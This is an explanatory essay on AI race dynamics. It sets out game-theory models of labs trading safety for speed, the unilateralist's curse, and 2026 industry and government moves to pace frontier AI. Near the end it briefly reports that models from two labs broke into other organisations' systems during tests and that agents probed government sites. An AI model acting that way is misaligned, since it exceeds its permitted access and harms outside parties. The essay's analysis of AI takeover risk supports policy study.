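People disagree widely about the launch risk. Gan compares the AI Futures Project's 75% with the forecasting group Samotsvety's 25% for a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100, and with medians of 5% to 10% in surveys of AI researchers. These numbers describe somewhat different events, and all are judgments. But replacing 5% with 75% changes the best wait by less than thirty years, while changing the hazard can reduce it from half a century to zero.

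Much of the uncertainty about the hazard is moral, because demographers know how many people die each year but not whether those deaths should count in the same way as extinction. The extinction hazard is largely guesswork. Ord's estimate for this century comes to about 0.18% a year, but it includes the danger from AI, so using all of it as the hazard of waiting would count some of the launch risk twice.

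Whether waiting is worthwhile also depends on the value of the benefits. In "The A.I. Dilemma" (2024), the economist Charles Jones asks how long to keep running an AI that speeds up economic growth but carries a constant yearly risk of extinction. Bostrom reports that the answer depends heavily on how quickly extra income loses value as people get richer, and that people should accept far more risk if AI also makes them live longer.

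An invented example shows how large the first effect can be. Suppose AI makes incomes grow by 10% a year but carries a 1% yearly risk of extinction, and a year of life is initially worth five times a year's income. If each doubling of income adds the same amount to wellbeing, the best choice is to run the AI for 50 years, with a 39% chance of extinction. If each doubling adds only half as much as the one before, the best choice is to stop after six years, with about a 6% chance of extinction.

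Nobody has measured how fast safety research reduces the chance of catastrophe. The rate depends on how many people and computers do the work and on whether they solve the right problems. Better evidence about the rate would be valuable even if it didn't speed up the research. In Gan's scenario, a regulator who knows only that productivity is at least 69% of the assumed level has to give up 13% of the value of customer services over five years to keep both promises. If the regulator knows that productivity is at least the assumed level, the loss falls to about 4%.

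## Why would people continue a search that is too dangerous?

People may continue a search that they all consider too dangerous, because whoever finishes first gains most of the benefit while everybody shares the danger. Suppose hurrying lets a company with 5,000 employees compete, but adds a 1% risk of killing everyone. The expected deaths are 50 employees and about 80 million other people. If the company slows down alone, it removes only its own part of the danger and may lose the benefit to a less careful rival.

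Even without competition, groups that care only about the common good can continue a search that is too dangerous, because a single group that misjudges the risk of a step can take it and endanger everyone.

### A race that rewards cutting corners

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams trying to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random skill between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is its skill minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds the AI. The AI works with probability equal to the winner's *s*, and otherwise causes a disaster.

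A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams. If *e* is 0, the team doesn't care who wins, and if *e* is 1, it considers losing to a rival as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are *n* teams, and none of them knows how skilled anybody is, including itself. If one team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of a rival is worth *se*, so the team gains ε*se*/μ. But it had a 1/*n* chance of winning anyway, and its AI is now more likely to fail, which costs it ε/*n*. The team stops cutting safety when the gain equals the cost, at

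*s* = μ/(*en*),

or at complete safety if μ/(*en*) is 1 or more. With three teams, full enmity and μ = 2, every team chooses a safety level of 2/3, and the chance of disaster is one in three.

Each team would do better if all three took full precautions. Each would still win a third of the time, and its chance of building a working AI would rise from 22% to 33%. But if only one team took full precautions, it would win less often, and its chance of success would fall to 19%.

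The chance of disaster also depends on what the teams know. The table uses the formulas from Armstrong and colleagues, again with full enmity and μ = 2.

| Number of teams | Nobody knows any team's skill | Each team knows only its own | Everybody knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 3 | 33% | 50% | 53% |
| 5 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

More teams make the race more dangerous here because each has a smaller chance of winning, and so less to lose by cutting safety. Knowledge of skill also adds danger, because a team that knows it is weak takes fewer precautions to compensate. When all the teams know each other's skill, the leader takes only as many precautions as its lead allows. With full enmity, a leader that is 0.3 ahead chooses a safety level of 0.3, which leaves a 70% chance of disaster.

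Less hostility between teams makes disaster much less likely. When three teams each know only their own skill, halving the hostility cuts the chance of disaster from 50% to 25%.

Both patterns have exceptions. If skill matters much more than cutting corners and each team knows only its own skill, extra teams can make the race safer. With μ = 6 and an enmity of 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the chance of disaster from about 2% to 0.5%, because only weak teams cut corners and the best of five teams is rarely weak. When enmity is low and skill matters little, it can be safer for teams to know everyone's skill than only their own.

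### Racing when the prize isn't worth it

In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, a working paper from the US National Bureau of Economic Research, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) study firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems at least as good as people at a wide range of intellectual work. The firms divide scarce resources between speed and safety. The paper similarly concludes that if more firms share the same total resources, the industry spends more of them on speed, and the risk of catastrophe rises.

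Above a critical market size, firms race to build AGI even though each expects to lose from it. Dziuda explains in UChicago Harris (2026), an account from the school of two of the economists, that a catastrophe would harm a firm whether or not it joined the race, so it might as well try to win.

In an invented example, a firm values winning a race at 100 and loses 200 in a catastrophe. If it stays out, two rivals race anyway with a 40% risk of catastrophe, so it expects to lose 80. If it joins, the risk rises to 45%, but the firm has a one in three chance of winning if there is no catastrophe. Its expected gain is about 18 and its expected loss is 90, for a total of about −72. The firm therefore does better by joining, although it would much prefer that nobody raced.

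This helps explain executives who warn about AI while spending billions on it. They may believe their warnings and still expect to do worse by stopping. It can also give a company a selfish reason to ask for regulation, since a rule that binds its rivals eases the pressure to cut back on safety.

More resources per firm always bring AGI sooner, but whether they raise or lower the risk of catastrophe depends on whether the market is above or below the critical size. With only a few firms, extra resources can make the race safer because each firm can do more safety work as well as move faster. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that mergers, or a cautious public project, can sometimes help.

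### How much of the speed comes from rivalry?

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) applies the 18-month scenario from the last section to three competing laboratories. If one rule held all three to the pace that maximised their combined payoff, development would take 69 months instead of 18, and the chance of catastrophe would be about 4% instead of 75%. This payoff counts only the laboratories' own gains and losses, so even they would be much better off if they all slowed down.

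Each laboratory hurries partly because it bears only some of the danger it adds, and partly because arriving first improves its odds of winning the prize. Gan estimates how much the risk would fall without each motive. The estimates depend on which motive is removed first. Averaged over both orders, competition for the prize accounts for 65% of the gap between 75% and 4%, or 44% of the corresponding gap if the risk at full speed is 25%.

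These shares depend on Gan's assumption that the laboratories put half their computing power into making AI more capable. Gan then works out how strong the rivalry must be for them to choose that. At that pace, another month of delay would lower the cumulative hazard by 0.083, but impatience and the shared danger justify giving up a reduction of only 0.0075, so Gan attributes the rest to rivalry. If real laboratories hurry for some other reason, such as overconfidence about safety, the model's estimate of rivalry's effect is too high.

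Surprisingly, complete openness would slow the race to the common pace. If every laboratory published its discoveries immediately, none could get ahead, and each would bear all the danger that its research added. In practice, open releases are late and incomplete, and foreign rivals can read them too.

### When rivals hold back by choice

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes this situation in the most common way, as a prisoner's dilemma. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would prefer that neither raced. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* disputes the comparison. Whether the comparison fits depends on how bad the rivals think a catastrophe would be for them.

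Suppose two companies compete for a prize worth 100. If both hold back, they share it safely. If only one races, it gets the whole prize unless there is a catastrophe, which has a 20% chance. If both race, they have equal chances of winning and the risk of catastrophe is 30%. The table shows a company's expected payoff for different losses in a catastrophe.

| Loss in a catastrophe | Rival holds back: race / hold back | Rival races: race / hold back |
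|---|---|---|
| 100 | 60 / 50 | 5 / −20 |
| 200 | 40 / 50 | −25 / −40 |
| 400 | 0 / 50 | −85 / −80 |

Only the first row is a prisoner's dilemma. In the second, each company wants to hold back if it trusts the other to do the same, so reliable inspections could be enough to stop the race. In the third, a company should hold back even if its rival doesn't.

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) find the same three possibilities when two firms can change speed at any time. In their model, safety advances at a fixed rate, and a disaster becomes possible whenever the leading firm gets ahead of safety. If the danger is low, the firms race. If it is moderate, they may either race or pace themselves. If the danger is high enough, racing is no longer an equilibrium. When the firms pace themselves, the leader pauses until safety or its rival catches up.

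However, firms that care only about profit can tolerate a lot of danger. Suppose racing together makes their profits grow by 20% a year, and safety advances at half their top speed. Slowing to the pace of safety would halve that growth, so in this model it is more profitable than racing only if the hazard of racing is above 10% a year. At a hazard of 5%, more than 25 times the yearly rate implied by Ord's guess, both firms would still do better by racing.

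Fudenberg and Koh also find that secrecy makes restraint harder, because a firm can build a larger lead before its rival notices. The earlier finding that knowledge increases the danger comes from the model by Armstrong and colleagues, in which teams choose their safety level once and can use knowledge of a rival only to decide how much safety to give up. Firms that meet repeatedly can also use that knowledge to catch a rival breaking an agreement, so outside inspectors are more useful when there is an agreement to enforce.

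### One mistaken group is enough

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, describe a danger that doesn't depend on selfishness. If several groups can each take a step that affects everyone, the most optimistic group decides whether it happens. If each of *N* groups has an independent chance *p* of wrongly judging a harmful step safe, the chance that at least one takes it is

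1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*N*</sup>.

If five groups each have an independent 10% chance of wrongly deciding to continue, the chance that at least one continues is 1 − 0.9<sup>5</sup>, or about 41%. With twenty groups it is 88%. Even if nearly every laboratory correctly decided not to create mirror bacteria, one could still create them.

Joseph Rotblat's decision in 1939 may be a real example. He realised that splitting uranium could start a chain reaction and at first decided to tell nobody. Other physicists may have made the same choice. When war broke out, he changed his mind because he feared a German bomb. He confided in colleagues, which set off Britain's atomic bomb project. He later concluded that he had overestimated the German threat and left the Manhattan Project.

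One remedy is for each group to assume that it is the only one in favour. The others' disagreement would then be evidence that it has made a mistake, so it should act only if the step looks clearly good, not just slightly better than doing nothing. Another remedy is to vote. If five groups follow the majority, they take the harmful step only if at least three of them are wrong, which lowers the chance from 41% to about 0.9%.

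Voting helps much less if the groups make the same mistake. If all five groups rely on one faulty safety test that misleads them 10% of the time, the chance that they wrongly go ahead is 10% with or without a vote. Deciding who votes is also difficult. A vote among those able to take the step leaves out people who gave up that ability because they thought the step was dangerous, such as biologists who abandoned work on mirror cells.

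Scientists have sometimes managed to wait for a joint decision. In 1974 American microbiologists agreed to stop research that combined DNA from different organisms. The halt lasted until a conference at Asilomar the following February, where they agreed on safety guidelines.

The same arithmetic applies to vetoes, including those that could keep a long reflection from ending. If a treaty to slow AI needs every government's signature, it could fail because one government wrongly thinks it harmful, even if all the governments mean well.

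*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* objects that people acting without permission have done more good than harm. Bostrom and colleagues concede that history doesn't clearly support their principle. For example, Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers about the Vietnam War, would probably have lost a vote among the officials who had access to them. But Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember the successes better, and that defiance may have been useful mainly because past societies were too obedient. The objection is also weaker for a search that could end in extinction, because society couldn't learn from that mistake as it can from most mistakes by mavericks.

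### What companies and governments did in 2026

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published a letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to control the pace of automated AI development. The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* reports that the first signatories included Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic. The number of signatories later passed 1,300. Mowshowitz points out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that they were asking for the means to slow down later, not for an immediate slowdown.

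OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some training that summer after their models broke into other organisations' systems during tests. The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?* reports that OpenAI's pause affected its most capable model, GPT-6 Astra, and lasted a little more than two weeks. OpenAI then released the model to a limited group of users. In September, Fortune (2026) reported that both companies were said to be working on more powerful models.

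In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (12 September 2026), Amodei called for slower progress in AI capabilities so that work on preventing the risks could keep up. He proposed first putting independent evaluators inside the companies with the same access as employees, then coordinating among companies in democratic countries, and finally reaching agreements that included authoritarian governments. Anthropic committed to having such evaluators.

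Sam Altman agreed the same day that companies needed to pace frontier AI development, and promised that OpenAI would accept evaluators too. Amodei wanted an exemption from antitrust law so that companies could coordinate, but Altman said companies could start on safety measures without one. Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right", but neither he nor Altman endorsed the whole plan, according to Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*. Mark Zuckerberg suggested that the industry didn't need a general slowdown, and said Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety concerns, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026).

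Governments were less receptive to a slowdown. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected one with the words "whoever wins AI wins", while China's *Global Times* called the proposal an attempt to hold back Chinese AI. On 25 September the United States announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" with China, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). Neither measure limits how fast anyone develops AI.

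Four days later, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. They promised four layers of safety controls and audits, but Gan points out that the accord has no penalties and no limit on speed. Audits could make each system safer, but every company would still gain as much from hurrying. In Gan's model, if the laboratories keep racing, making them all spend a quarter of their computing power on safety lowers the risk only from 75% to 54%.

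By early December, Amodei had published a second essay with principles for legislation. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists them, including a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems would improve themselves without human help. This would directly limit the pace of AI development, but it is only a proposal.

### The case against slowing down

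The most common objection to stopping is that rivals would carry on. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) notes that critics of regulation, including the Trump administration, already cite the risk of losing ground to competitors. AI companies' own employees accept much of this argument. According to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, they argue in a letter that no company or country can slow things down alone.

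Whether finishing first would help depends on which danger people fear most. It could prevent a hostile government from controlling a superintelligence, but if nobody could control one, it would only change which laboratory causes the catastrophe. Someone who takes both dangers seriously has a good reason not to slow down alone, but also a strong reason to want an agreement that each side can check.

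Slowing down also delays the benefits. Amodei himself believes that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and writes that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan notes that slower development makes customers wait longer both for better models and for the computing power that developers could release to them once the work was finished.

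Enforcement also requires someone with the power to see what the laboratories are doing and stop them. The US government has already used some of this power. In July Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic had suspended two models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and that officials had forced OpenAI to delay the full release of another model. Those measures restricted access to finished models, but limiting research would require much closer supervision inside the companies.

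Fudenberg and Koh cite critics who warn that government intervention could mainly protect the leading firms and their profits. The models partly support this worry, because having fewer competitors usually makes the race safer but leaves more power with those that remain. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects to letting the industry set the pace, and notes that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares when Amodei called for a slowdown. That is a good reason not to let Anthropic write the rules, but it doesn't show that the race is safe, since a company can profit from a rule that everyone needs.

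### Do the pauses count against the race model?

The summer pauses mostly fit the race model, in which competitors can still take precautions but take fewer than they would all prefer. In the first example, every team still chose two thirds of full safety. After their models had attacked outside organisations, OpenAI and Anthropic had commercial and legal reasons to stop and investigate, whatever they thought about the risk to humanity. The pauses were also short. Two weeks is about 1% of the 51 months that a common rule would add to development in Gan's scenario.

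Other events fit less well. Two leading rivals held back at around the same time, and OpenAI then matched Anthropic's promise on evaluators. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues expect a convincing commitment by one firm to make its competitors more cautious, and Fudenberg and Koh show how rivals can restrain themselves when the danger is high. Gan is less optimistic and finds that when only one laboratory adopts the slower pace, the others slow only part of the way. The events don't settle this disagreement. Each company had incidents of its own to investigate, so neither pause was necessarily a response to the other, and accepting evaluators is a much smaller sacrifice than giving up a lead.

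OpenAI's decisions later in September are stronger evidence against the simplest version of the model. The Associated Press reported, in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites...* (2026), that the company would resume training only when it was confident it had additional safeguards. OpenAI also shelved the October release of its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after internal safety tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). No rule required OpenAI to give up the release, which is a real sacrifice in a race. But OpenAI could also have lost its customers by releasing a model that doesn't reliably stay within its instructions. A clearer test would be a company that had a model it could sell safely but thought too dangerous to build on, and that stayed paused while a rival overtook it.
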